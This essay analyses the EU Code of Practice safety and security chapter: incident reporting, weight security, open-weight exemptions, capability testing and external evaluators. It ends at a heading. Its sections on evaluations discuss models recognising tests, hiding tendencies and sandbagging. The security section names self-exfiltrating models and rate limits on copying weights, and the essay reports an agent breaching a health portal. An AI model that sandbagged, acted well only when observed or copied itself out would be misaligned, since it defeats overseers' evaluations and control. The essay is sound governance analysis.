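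The first report covers the dates, the harm and its victims, the chain of events, the model and its involvement, the company's response, and anything the authorities should do. If the company doesn't yet know something, it records the gap and reports anyway. This rule addresses the kind of delay that *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) describes. OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of the company's agents had breached the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later admitted that it should have shared its preliminary findings before completing its internal investigation.

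Until an incident is resolved, the company must send an update at least every four weeks. A final report with a root cause analysis is due within 60 days of resolution. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the duties in Commitment 9 cover the model's whole lifecycle, not only the period after deployment.

A cyber breach may not by itself count as a serious incident, although the table suggests it does. The Act's definition, as quoted by the law firm DLA Piper (2025), covers death and serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringements of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, but it doesn't mention cybersecurity. The chapter's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over its own wording, so a signatory could argue that the five-day deadline applies only to breaches that also cause one of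 the harms in the Act.

Fischer and Presta point out that Commission guidance includes cybersecurity breaches but isn't binding. Signatories have less room than other providers to ignore it, because the chapter's recitals direct them to interpret the text in line with guidance from the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Fischer and Presta think the definition arguably excludes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, while Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that it was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

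The chapter also has lighter requirements for near misses, where a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Signatories must consider them when they assess risk, but have to tell the AI Office about them only as background to an actual incident. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026, recommends making near-miss reports compulsory. The brief also notes that the EU doesn't require an independent investigation of an incident. Under Commitment 9, the company that built the model investigates what went wrong.

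### Protecting the model from theft

Commitment 6 sets rules for the "adequate" cybersecurity that the Act requires, to protect a model from unauthorised access and above all from theft of its parameters. Anyone who steals the parameters can run the model without the company's filters and retrain it to stop refusing requests.

The company first sets a Security Goal, which names the attackers it intends to keep out. These include at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes the external group as roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to EUR 1 million on one operation. They already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. Insiders include disgruntled employees, industrial spies who get hired, and AI models that try to copy themselves out.

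This minimum doesn't include foreign intelligence services, but the company must add any other attackers it expects and take into account what its current and future models can do. A company with one of the world's most capable models would find it hard to argue that no state wants to steal it.

Appendix 4 then lists security objectives in five groups, each objective paired with at least one way to achieve it:

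- General security, such as multi-factor authentication, phishing filters and regular software updates.
- Stored parameters. The company keeps a register of every copy, receives alerts if someone copies the parameters to an unmanaged device, and encrypts them.
- Access while the model is running. Only authorised people and software can reach the parameters, and the company reviews those permissions at least every six months.
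- Insiders. The measures include background checks, training, and sandboxes that isolate models from other systems.
- Assurance that the rest works, for example through simulated attacks, rewards for outsiders who find flaws, and a team that responds to alerts.

The listed measures for running models include a limit on how fast data can leave. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief with a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 27 minutes. If the interface allowed only one megabyte per second, the same theft would take 23 days, giving the security team a much better chance of noticing.

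A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective, but must justify the replacement in its Model Report. It may also phase in the measures as a model becomes more capable. It must keep the measures in place until it publishes the model's parameters or securely deletes them.

This is probably the most concrete part of the chapter, since an inspector can check whether a register of copies exists and is complete. The wording on outside review is looser. Independent validation is an objective only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that trusts its own security team could decide that it doesn't need any.

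### When a better model is free to download

Commitment 6 doesn't apply to a model if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. The chapter doesn't explain the exemption, which presumably exists because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

The exemption covers models close to the frontier because open-weight models, whose parameters are public, aren't far behind closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of capability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The gap was only 64 days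 when Moonshot released the parameters on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind.

On these figures, a model that leads the world at release could fall outside Commitment 6 within a few months. The exact timing depends on the measure, which the chapter doesn't specify. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from another Artificial Analysis index, on which Kimi scored 55 and Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. All three closed models became inferior to Kimi on 4 November by that index. But Fable 5.1 at least matches Kimi on the index that Raschka used, so Anthropic would still have to protect it under the chapter.

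Other measures give longer gaps. The research group Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions aren't available to developers. A company that wanted the exemption early would therefore have a reason to prefer public benchmarks.

A single score also hides differences between skills. A closed model could be weaker than Kimi overall but more capable in virology, so stealing it would give someone trying to make a weapon help that Kimi couldn't provide. The chapter's recitals call for an interpretation focused on systemic risk, which favours comparing the models on each dangerous capability. But the exemption refers only to "the model's capabilities", which a company could read as an overall score.

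The exemption probably matters little to the leading companies. They must still protect their newer models, which no open-weight model matches and which are often on the same networks as the exempt ones. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the gap between the best downloadable model and the best model inside a company is likely to be wider than three months. The exemption mainly benefits developers some way behind the frontier. It is a sensible concession to them, because defences against a million-euro attack would be expensive and would protect little.

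The exemption makes a signatory's security duties depend on other companies' decisions. Moonshot wasn't on the Commission's list of signatories in September 2026, yet its release may have ended a commitment that several signatories had made. The exemption also covers only Commitment 6. Article 55 has no such exception, so it still requires an exempt provider to have adequate security, and the AI Office could disagree with the provider about what is adequate for a model that nobody has much reason to steal.

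### Which commitments depend on capability?

Some of the commitments that apply to every covered model require more for a capable model than for a weak one. The table sorts all ten commitments by how much a model's capability changes what the company must do. This sorting is an interpretation, since the chapter doesn't classify its commitments this way.

| Type | Commitment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
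| Capability-triggered | 4. Risk acceptance | The decision depends mainly on which tiers the model has reached |
| Capability-triggered | 5. Safety mitigations | The safeguards depend largely on the tier |
| Mixed | 3. Risk analysis | Every model needs tests, but a similarly safe or safer one needs no external evaluators |
| Mixed | 6. Security mitigations | There is a minimum set of attackers, but the goal rises with capability and weaker models may be exempt |
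| Mixed | 7. Model Reports | Every model needs a report at release, but only the most capable need six-monthly updates |
| Standing | 1. Framework | Every signatory with a covered model needs one, even if no model has reached a tier |
| Standing | 2. Risk identification | The company must look for systemic risks in every model and always assess the four specified ones |
| Standing | 8. Responsibility | The company must assign the same kinds of responsibility whatever its models can do |
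| Standing | 9. Serious incidents | Harm triggers the report, whatever the model's tier |
| Standing | 10. Documentation | The company keeps records on every model, and only the published summaries depend on risk |

Commitment 8 is the clearest standing duty. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists the four responsibilities a company must assign: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that this management works. Resources for these responsibilities should match the risk, but a company must assign all four even if its only model is far below every tier.

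### How an incident can reopen the decision

The standing duties also produce information that can change a capability decision. Suppose the model in the timeline had the test result from the earlier safety-margin example. It solved 12 of 100 hacking tasks, and with a 10% elicitation allowance the company placed it just below the 20% cyber tier and released it.

On 8 November 2027, the company learns that criminals have used the model to break into a hospital's records. It treats this as a serious cybersecurity breach and sends its first report by 13 November. Its investigation finds that the criminals had written software that let the model retry failed steps. The company repeats its test with similar software, and the model now solves 18 tasks, which is too close to 20% to rule out that it has reached the tier. The company must apply the safeguards that its Framework requires for that tier,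 or restrict or withdraw the model until it can judge the risk acceptable.

Measure 7.6 lists serious incidents and near misses as possible grounds for updating the Model Report. When such grounds exist, Measure 1.2 requires a new full assessment, including a new decision on whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 1.3, an incident can also be a reason to review the Framework, so the company might have to change its tiers or its elicitation allowance for later models.

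Monitoring can have the same effect before anyone is hurt. Measure 3.5 requires companies to gather information after release that could show a risk to be unacceptable, for example from user feedback, bug bounties or discussions on public forums. According to CADE, the AI Office discussed how information on real-world use could complement pre-release evaluations at the July 2026 meeting of the Signatory Taskforce. Users try far more things with a model than any test team can. Companies learn less this way about models that people download and run on their own machines.

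The connection is weaker on timing, because the company must report the break-in within five days but has a "reasonable amount of time" to update the Model Report. The model could therefore stay on sale unchanged for weeks after the AI Office learns of the hospital break-in. The company also judges for itself whether the incident has materially undermined its justification, and it could argue that the criminals would have succeeded without the model.

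Measure 7.6 also mentions serious incidents and near misses involving "a similar model", so a break-in carried out using one company's model could be a reason for its competitors to reassess theirs. To do that, they would need to know how the attackers drew such strong capabilities out of the model. As GovAI points out, the EU rules don't require developers to share such lessons routinely, and a competitor that knows only what the news reported may not realise that its own tests missed the same technique.

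## Can tests show that a model is below a tier?

A company can omit a tier's safeguards only if it can justify treating its model as below that tier. Its main evidence will usually be tests that the model failed, and a model can fail a test for reasons that have little to do with its abilities. Appendix 3 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets testing standards that should make such results more trustworthy.

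### What Appendix 3 requires

The standards apply to the full risk assessment, and every evaluation in it must have three qualities:

- internal validity: the result is correct for the test itself, with no broken tool or leaked answer behind the score
- external validity: the result carries over to situations outside the test
- reproducibility: someone who repeats the test in the same way gets a consistent result

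The company must also use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, which can include more computing time, better tools, carefully written prompts or extra training. At a minimum, the appendix requires testers to match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model in the company's own risk scenarios, and to test the model the way people are expected to use it, including with the tools that similar models already have.

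The first minimum can require more than putting a list of questions to the model, for example if a scenario involves a criminal group with its own programmers. If the company plans to publish the model's parameters, its testers should try retraining it, because anyone who downloads it can do the same. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 training examples were enough to reverse attempts to make a model "unlearn" harmful knowledge.

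Evaluation teams must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. Signs of this include a relevant PhD, three years of work in the field, or having designed a widely used test. The team needs access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal can look like an inability. It also needs enough computing power to repeat runs, engineers who can find bugs that lower scores, and adequate time, such as the 20 business days the chapter suggests.

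A company could meet all of these requirements for how it tests and still get a misleadingly low score, because "state of the art" only means as good as the field can manage.

### How much a low score is worth

Suppose a company thinks, before testing, that there is an even chance that its model has reached a tier. A model below the tier always scores low. A model that has reached it also scores low with probability m, because the testers miss the capability. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a low-scoring model has in fact reached the tier is:

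m ÷ (1 + m)

If the testers miss a capability 5% of the time, the remaining chance that the model has it is just under 5%. If they miss it 30% of the time, the chance is 23%, and if they miss it half the time, it is 33%. A low score always makes the capability less likely, but with mediocre elicitation it leaves a risk that few people would accept for a biological weapon.

Nobody knows m for a real test. To measure it, a company would have to count how often its testers missed the capability in models known to have it. Measure 3.2 lists "model organisms", which are models that researchers build to have a particular property, among the possible methods. They give an estimate of m, but a planted capability may be easier to find than one that arose by itself.

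A second test helps only if it fails in different ways from the first. Two independent tests that each miss the capability 30% of the time will both miss it 9% of the time, which cuts the remaining chance that the model has it from 23% to 8%. If the second team uses the same prompts and tools as the first, it may miss the capability whenever the first team does, in which case the chance stays at 23%.

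### When the tasks are too easy

A test can show that a model is below a tier only if it contains tasks at that tier's level and the model fails them. Researchers call a test saturated when a model solves nearly all of its tasks. The score then shows the model's minimum ability, but not how much more capable it might be.

In June 2026, METR ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that had defeated every public model METR had previously evaluated. METR could not establish an upper bound, and wrote that it would need more hard tasks to do so by testing alone. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. It had to base this judgment partly on past trends, some information from Anthropic, and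 mistakes it had noticed in the model's work, such as choosing poor measures of success to pursue.

Harder tasks take a lot of expert time to make. METR's second cyber tier, for example, includes 40-hour hacking challenges. To measure how long human experts take on 50 of them, with ten experts attempting each, a company would need 20,000 hours of expert time, or about ten years of full-time work for one person. Models may have improved before the test is ready.

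Saturation is less of a problem when a company is willing to treat the tier as reached. If a model solves every task, the test has clearly not shown that the model is below that tier, and the company can apply the safeguards. The problem arises when the company wants to argue that the model is still below the next tier.

### When the model recognises the test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. It might hide a tendency it would show in real use, or it might sandbag, which is researchers' term for doing worse than it can. Appendix 3 requires techniques that minimise the risk of such deception.

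Anthropic measures test recognition in its automated behavioural audit, a large set of simulated situations in which it looks for bad behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the figures for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, are the highest among Anthropic's recent models. In 43% of the transcripts, the model internally treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

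These percentages don't show how wrong the audit is. Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or even in which direction, recognition changes the model's behaviour, which is cheema's main complaint. If recognition suppressed all bad behaviour in those 43% of transcripts and made no difference to the rest, the true rate would be 1 ÷ 0.57, or about 1.75 times the measured rate. A company could correct for that. But if the model mainly recognises the most dangerous scenarios, perhaps because they look the most artificial, the audit could miss nearly all the behaviour that matters.

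This makes good results hard to interpret. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model did better on the behavioural audit than any the company had tested before. That result may partly reflect real improvement and partly good behaviour under observation.

A model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show whether it has recognised a test. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's finding that this earlier model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that this wasn't yet distorting the results much, but expected later models to get better at recognising tests and to mention it less.

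The problem is probably worst for loss of control, which depends on propensity (what a model tends to do) as much as capability. A model would need a reason to fail a hacking test on purpose and would have to hide the attempt from its testers, but it can behave well while being watched just by doing what its training rewarded. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibilities that models have stronger covert capabilities and recognize tests more often than the company believes.

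### What happened when novices went into a laboratory

Even an accurate score measures only performance on test tasks, while a tier depends on the harm someone could do with the model. For biology, the best public evidence on the gap between the two is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

The researchers recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them eight weeks in a real laboratory in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together modelled the production of a virus from its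 genetic sequence. The people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The group with models did slightly worse, but the difference was not statistically significant.

This is somewhat reassuring, because the same generation of models had outperformed experts on biology benchmarks. High benchmark scores evidently don't translate directly into help for a beginner in a lab. Participants had trouble getting accurate answers to specific questions, and for one task the models often gave them incorrect details. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

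But the trial was too small to rule out a worrying effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them, but far fewer people succeeded, which left little to compare. The 95% interval for the ratio of the success rate with the models to the rate without them ran from 0.24 to 2.62. From a baseline of 6.6%, the data are compatible with models raising a novice's chance of success to about 17%.

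The researchers' calculation of statistical power supports the same conclusion. The trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. From a base success rate of 6.6%, doubling or tripling the odds would give rates of about 12% or 17%. So even if the models had nearly tripled the number of people who finished, the trial would have had a more than one in four chance of missing the effect.

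Other results suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. Participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. This range probably rules out a very large effect on a typical task for similar novices using similar models.

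The result is much weaker evidence about anyone else. The participants are a fair match for the likely misuser, as Appendix 3 requires, if the scenario involves an untrained individual, but not if it involves trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and ask a better question. Participants' use of the models also varied a great deal, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image for analysis. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate and point out that newer specialised systems make fewer of the errors that held participants back.

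The trial was also slow. It took 39 daily sessions, nearly twice the appendix's example of 20 business days, and the results appeared almost six months after the last session. A company can't wait that long to decide on a release, and if it uses a published trial instead, its evidence is about older models.

Test settings can also make a system look more dependable than it is. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude ran a small vending machine business. With improved models and better oversight, it did much better in Anthropic's offices. The same system then lost over $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*'s headquarters, where it gave away a games console and ordered live fish. Nothing dangerous happened, but a test in Anthropic's offices would have poorly predicted how the system behaved with a different group of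 people. Appendix 3's rule that tests should match the expected use helps only as far as a company can foresee that use.

### How Anthropic decides without proof

Anthropic's system cards, the public reports it issues with new models, show a signatory making these decisions. They are separate from the confidential Model Reports that go to the AI Office. Anthropic's two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which covers help with known types, and CB-2, which covers help with novel ones.

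Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 says that the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2. Anthropic doesn't have to prove that Opus 5.5 could help someone make a known weapon, since it applies the safeguards anyway. For CB-2, it has to argue that the model lacks a capability. It argues that Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in that model. According to Anthropic, these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

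That argument is reasonable, but it depends on the judgement about the earlier model being right. Anthropic's June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. The threshold may also have changed, because the August Risk Report lists an updated threshold for novel weapons among the changes since the previous report.

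Anthropic again decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of an exercise in which people worked with the model for 16 hours on demanding scientific problems. One scenario involved viruses that infect bacteria, and another rare earths.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 13 of 16 participants in one scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, thought the task impossible in the time without the model | Large help |
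| Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5 | Large and growing help |
| No report to date had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility | Little usable output |
| The model overestimated how new its ideas were and cited work of only shallow relevance | Weak scientific judgement |
| Teams had significant problems with the product and its tools, not necessarily with the model | The low scores may partly reflect poor elicitation |

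The estimate of time saved rose by nearly 80% between two models released seven weeks apart. Anthropic evidently gave more weight to the low feasibility scores and the failures of judgement. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold, and doubts that this method would catch a sudden jump in ability beforehand. The question matters because the chapter requires tiers to be measurable, and a company can collect many measurements without deciding what result would change its conclusion.

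The decision on AI research was closer. Anthropic found the threshold unmet for Opus 5.5 partly because its internal measures showed no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in early November that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not triggered the relevant threshold, and Mowshowitz disagreed. With the kind of safety margin the chapter requires, it would be hard to say that an estimate of 1.9 rules out a doubling.

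### What precaution solves, and what it costs

When tests can't rule out that a model has reached a tier, the best available approach is to treat the tier as reached. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all added safeguards to new models on this basis, as Bengio and colleagues note. This approach removes the reward for weak testing, because a company can't avoid safeguards merely by failing to find a capability.

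This precaution works for only one tier at a time, though, because the company must always show that its model hasn't reached some higher tier. Anthropic no longer has to show that its model is below CB-1, but it now has to show that the model is below CB-2, where the possible harm is greater and the tests are harder to design. A company that applied precaution without limit would have to treat every model as having reached every tier.

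A company that takes the precautionary approach also makes a claim about its safeguards instead of the model's capability. Safeguards are easier to test than capability, since a company can attack its own filters, but they are far from perfect. Bengio and colleagues report that prompt injection, which uses inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards, succeeded about half the time when attackers had ten attempts.

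The burden falls largely on people with legitimate work. Suppose that ten out of a million biology questions come from someone planning an attack, and a filter catches 99% of dangerous questions but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. The filter would block nearly all ten, along with about 10,000 questions from students, doctors and researchers. These numbers are invented, but searches for something rare typically produce this imbalance. Anthropic accepted a tradeoff of this kind with Opus 5.5, when it temporarily set a wider margin against attempts to get around its cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false alarms.

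A developer can make safeguards less of an obstacle to beneficial work by selling the same model in two forms. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable as having strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, which allow anyone to use it. Organisations doing beneficial work in those fields can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. But vetting takes time, and a small laboratory or an independent security researcher may find it harder to qualify than a large company.

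The trial by Hong and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much precaution may have reduced risk in 2025. The participants were beginners, and they got at most modest help from models in the same families that had prompted the extra safeguards. In hindsight, the safeguards may have blocked many harmless requests to prevent a small increase in risk from novices. But nobody had that evidence when the models came out, and it doesn't cover skilled attackers, who might have gained more.

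### Who may test from outside

Appendix 3.5 requires the company to have independent external evaluators test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to its own team. The external evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience in testing models and adequate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their test inputs and outputs without their permission, which helps keep the tests out of the model's training data.

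A company may go without external evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model qualifies for the exemption for similarly safe or safer models. The second is when it fails to appoint qualified evaluators despite searching early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notifying any evaluators it identifies. In the second case, it must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The appendix doesn't specify how much wider the safety margin should be.

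The second exception could matter a lot if evaluators are scarce. Suppose ten providers each release three models a year and each model needs outside tests for four risks. That makes 120 evaluations, or six each for 20 organisations. At 20 business days per evaluation, each organisation would spend about half its working year on them. Few organisations can cover both virology and hacking, so the real shortage could be worse.

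A company could also make the shortage worse by offering terms that good evaluators refuse, or by rejecting applicants as unqualified. The AI Office is developing a way to score evaluators that might limit this. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, from 21 October 2026, describes a July workshop where the AI Office presented its proposal to experts from 19 organisations. The scores would cover qualification (knowledge of the risk and skill in evaluation) and independence (freedom from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence).

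Participants were broadly positive but raised concerns and suggested clarifying how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office says its answers reflect its current views and may change as the field develops. If the Office publishes clear criteria, a company will find it harder to claim that nobody suitable applied, or to appoint a friendly consultancy.

METR's work for Anthropic shows why independence is hard to assess. For Opus 5.5, METR worked under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary METR drafted before METR approved the final text. METR had access to the model for ten business days, half as long as in the appendix's example, and used five tasks. It stated that it did not aim to verify compliance with any particular threshold. Its work may therefore be useful evidence for a tier decision without being the kind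 of evaluation that Appendix 3.5 calls for.

Outside evaluators can also depend on the company for their evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied primarily on background trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and used its own tests as a supplement. For Mythos 5.2, METR recorded its observations on 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and later referred readers to a report for which it had much more internal information. Evaluators with inside access may learn more, but that access raises further questions about their independence.

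### How far outside testing helps

Outside testing helps with some of the weaknesses of capability tests much more than with others. The table gives an assessment of each.

| Weakness | What outsiders can add | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Under-elicitation | Different prompts, tools and expertise, so that they may find what the company missed | Ten or 20 days may be too short, and attackers have no deadline |
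| Test recognition | Unfamiliar scenarios and a second reading of the model's reasoning | An outside test is still a test, and the model may recognise it too |
| Saturated benchmarks | Private tasks that no company has trained on | METR's hardest tasks could not put an upper bound on Mythos 5 |
| The gap between tests and harm | Specialists in the risk, and trials with real users | Good trials take months and describe older models |
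| Thresholds without a number | A second opinion on whether the model has reached one | The company still defines the threshold |

Outside testing helps most clearly with under-elicitation, where tests fail to bring out a capability the model has, because one successful demonstration by an outsider can overturn any number of low scores. If the outsiders also fail to find the capability, that is weaker evidence, particularly if they used the company's tools and learned about the model from its staff. The AI Office could therefore learn more from how an outside team worked than from its agreement with the company.

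Independent evaluators may get more time after release. Measure 3.5 requires a company to give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable version on the market, and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model counts as similarly safe or safer. The company may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. These evaluators could spend months looking for a capability that a pre-release team had days to find, but customers would be using the model in the meantime.

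## Can documents show that a provider does what it says?

The chapter's standing duties mostly produce documents, such as Frameworks, Model Reports and charts of who is responsible for which risk. The AI Office has to infer how a company behaves from documents that the company itself writes.

Suppose two signatories each appoint a chief risk officer who may object to any launch, and each keeps minutes of its launch meetings. One officer has a staff of thirty and several weeks to study each model. The other works alone and receives a 300-page assessment the evening before the meeting. Both companies could send the AI Office the same organisation chart and equally tidy minutes. Counting objections wouldn't show which officer is effective either, because an officer who has never objected may be ineffective or may work at a company whose models were all safe.

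### What "appropriate" and "state of the art" mean

Signatories promise "appropriate" safeguards, scenarios and resources, and a "state-of-the-art" Framework. The glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) defines both terms, along with a third that links them:

- A measure is appropriate if it is "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk.
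- Best practice is whatever providers of models with systemic risk accept among themselves as the best way to do this at a given time.
- The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that ...".

Best practice therefore depends on the industry's opinion of its own methods. If every provider used a weak filter and believed nothing better existed, the weak filter would be best practice. The industry can't lower the state of the art by agreement, because the state of the art also depends on outside research. But the glossary doesn't specify who decides where the forefront is.

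An appropriate measure can be best practice, state of the art or something newer still. Under the recitals, appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the systemic risk, which hardly any test of a frontier model could do. A signatory must also keep a justification for the methods it relies on and give it to the AI Office on request. The Office can then examine the signatory's reasoning, but this document is also written by the signatory.

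The standard can rise without any change to the Code. For example, the chapter requires only quick interim tests during training unless their results are worrying. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) argues that developers should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally, the documentation would amount to a safety case, a comprehensive, evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and describes its guidelines as early. Even so, if OpenAI starts working this way, a rival's Framework could stop being state of the art even though the rival has changed nothing. The rival could reply that a published guideline isn't state of the art until someone shows that it reduces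 risk.

There is a similar dispute over the compute used for monitoring. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead. It isn't obvious whether every other signatory should now accept the same overhead.

The Future Society's *Determining the State of the Art in General-Purpose AI Risk Management* (2026), which summarises a memo that the nonprofit wrote with AIGI, offers a way to settle such disputes. Anyone could advance the state of the art, including academics and civil society groups, if their claims survived peer review, independent reproduction or structured questioning of experts. A measure would have to meet three criteria:

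- availability: providers can technically adopt it
- proportionality: it strikes the best balance between effectiveness and burden, with more demanding measures justified where the risk is high or uncertain
- verifiability: people other than the provider can scrutinise the claims made for it

OpenAI's monitoring might meet the first criterion, since other companies also have computers to spare for it. Whether it meets the second depends on how much misbehaviour it catches for its 20%. Nobody outside OpenAI can judge that without data, so the third criterion matters. The Future Society accepts partial disclosure where full details would create security problems or make a method less effective.

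Under the proposal, the AI Office would assess the evidence, with help from the Scientific Panel where necessary, and list accepted measures in a register. Only some readers would have access to sensitive details. An official could then compare a Framework with the register as it stood on a particular date, which is much easier than arguing about where the forefront was. However, companies might do no more than the register lists. The Office would have trouble arguing that a company should have used a method it hadn't yet listed, so slow updates to the register could hold the standard down.

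### How company frameworks score

Outsiders have tried to measure how much AI companies commit to in their frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues, working at the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the public frameworks of twelve AI companies against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from risk management in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and finance.

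Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and Cohere the lowest, 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied the best commitment any of the twelve had made on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Score with the best commitments combined |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and security) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
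| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

The gap is widest for governance, which covers much of the same ground as Commitment 8. Other industries have appointed independent risk officers and involved internal auditors for decades, and neither step requires a scientific breakthrough. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was also zero. Anthropic scored 75% on that last criterion, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42 each scored 25% for mentioning a related role.

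Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for previously unknown risks. None reached 25% on defining a risk tolerance, the most risk the company will accept. For loss of control, they mostly described research they hoped to do, with few safeguards. Many attached phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" to important steps like pausing development, and left it unclear who had the final say. The chapter itself often uses "as appropriate", so a company could copy its wording into a Framework and be no easier to hold to account.

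The low percentages are best read as a measure of how far an outsider could hold each company to its word. The graders scored whether a commitment was present, and did not judge its quality or check whether the company kept it. A company that promises little would therefore score badly even if it does a lot. Siméon Campos, one of the graders, had also co-written the risk management framework behind the criteria, and different criteria would give different numbers. The twelve documents were public, and the AI Office receives fuller versions from signatories.

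That reading fits an earlier finding. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched company documents to the Code's safety and security measures. For most measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. So companies often write about the right subjects, but rarely specifically enough for their claims to be checked.

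Providers may have a legal reason to stay vague. Stelling and colleagues note that California's frontier AI law sets fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. A company that tests for 18 days breaks its framework if it promised 20, but probably not if it promised only "sufficient" testing. Punishing broken promises therefore encourages vague ones, unless a regulator also requires precision. The chapter requires capability tiers to be measurable, but it has no equally firm rule for most standing duties.

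### OpenAI's Framework beside the chapter

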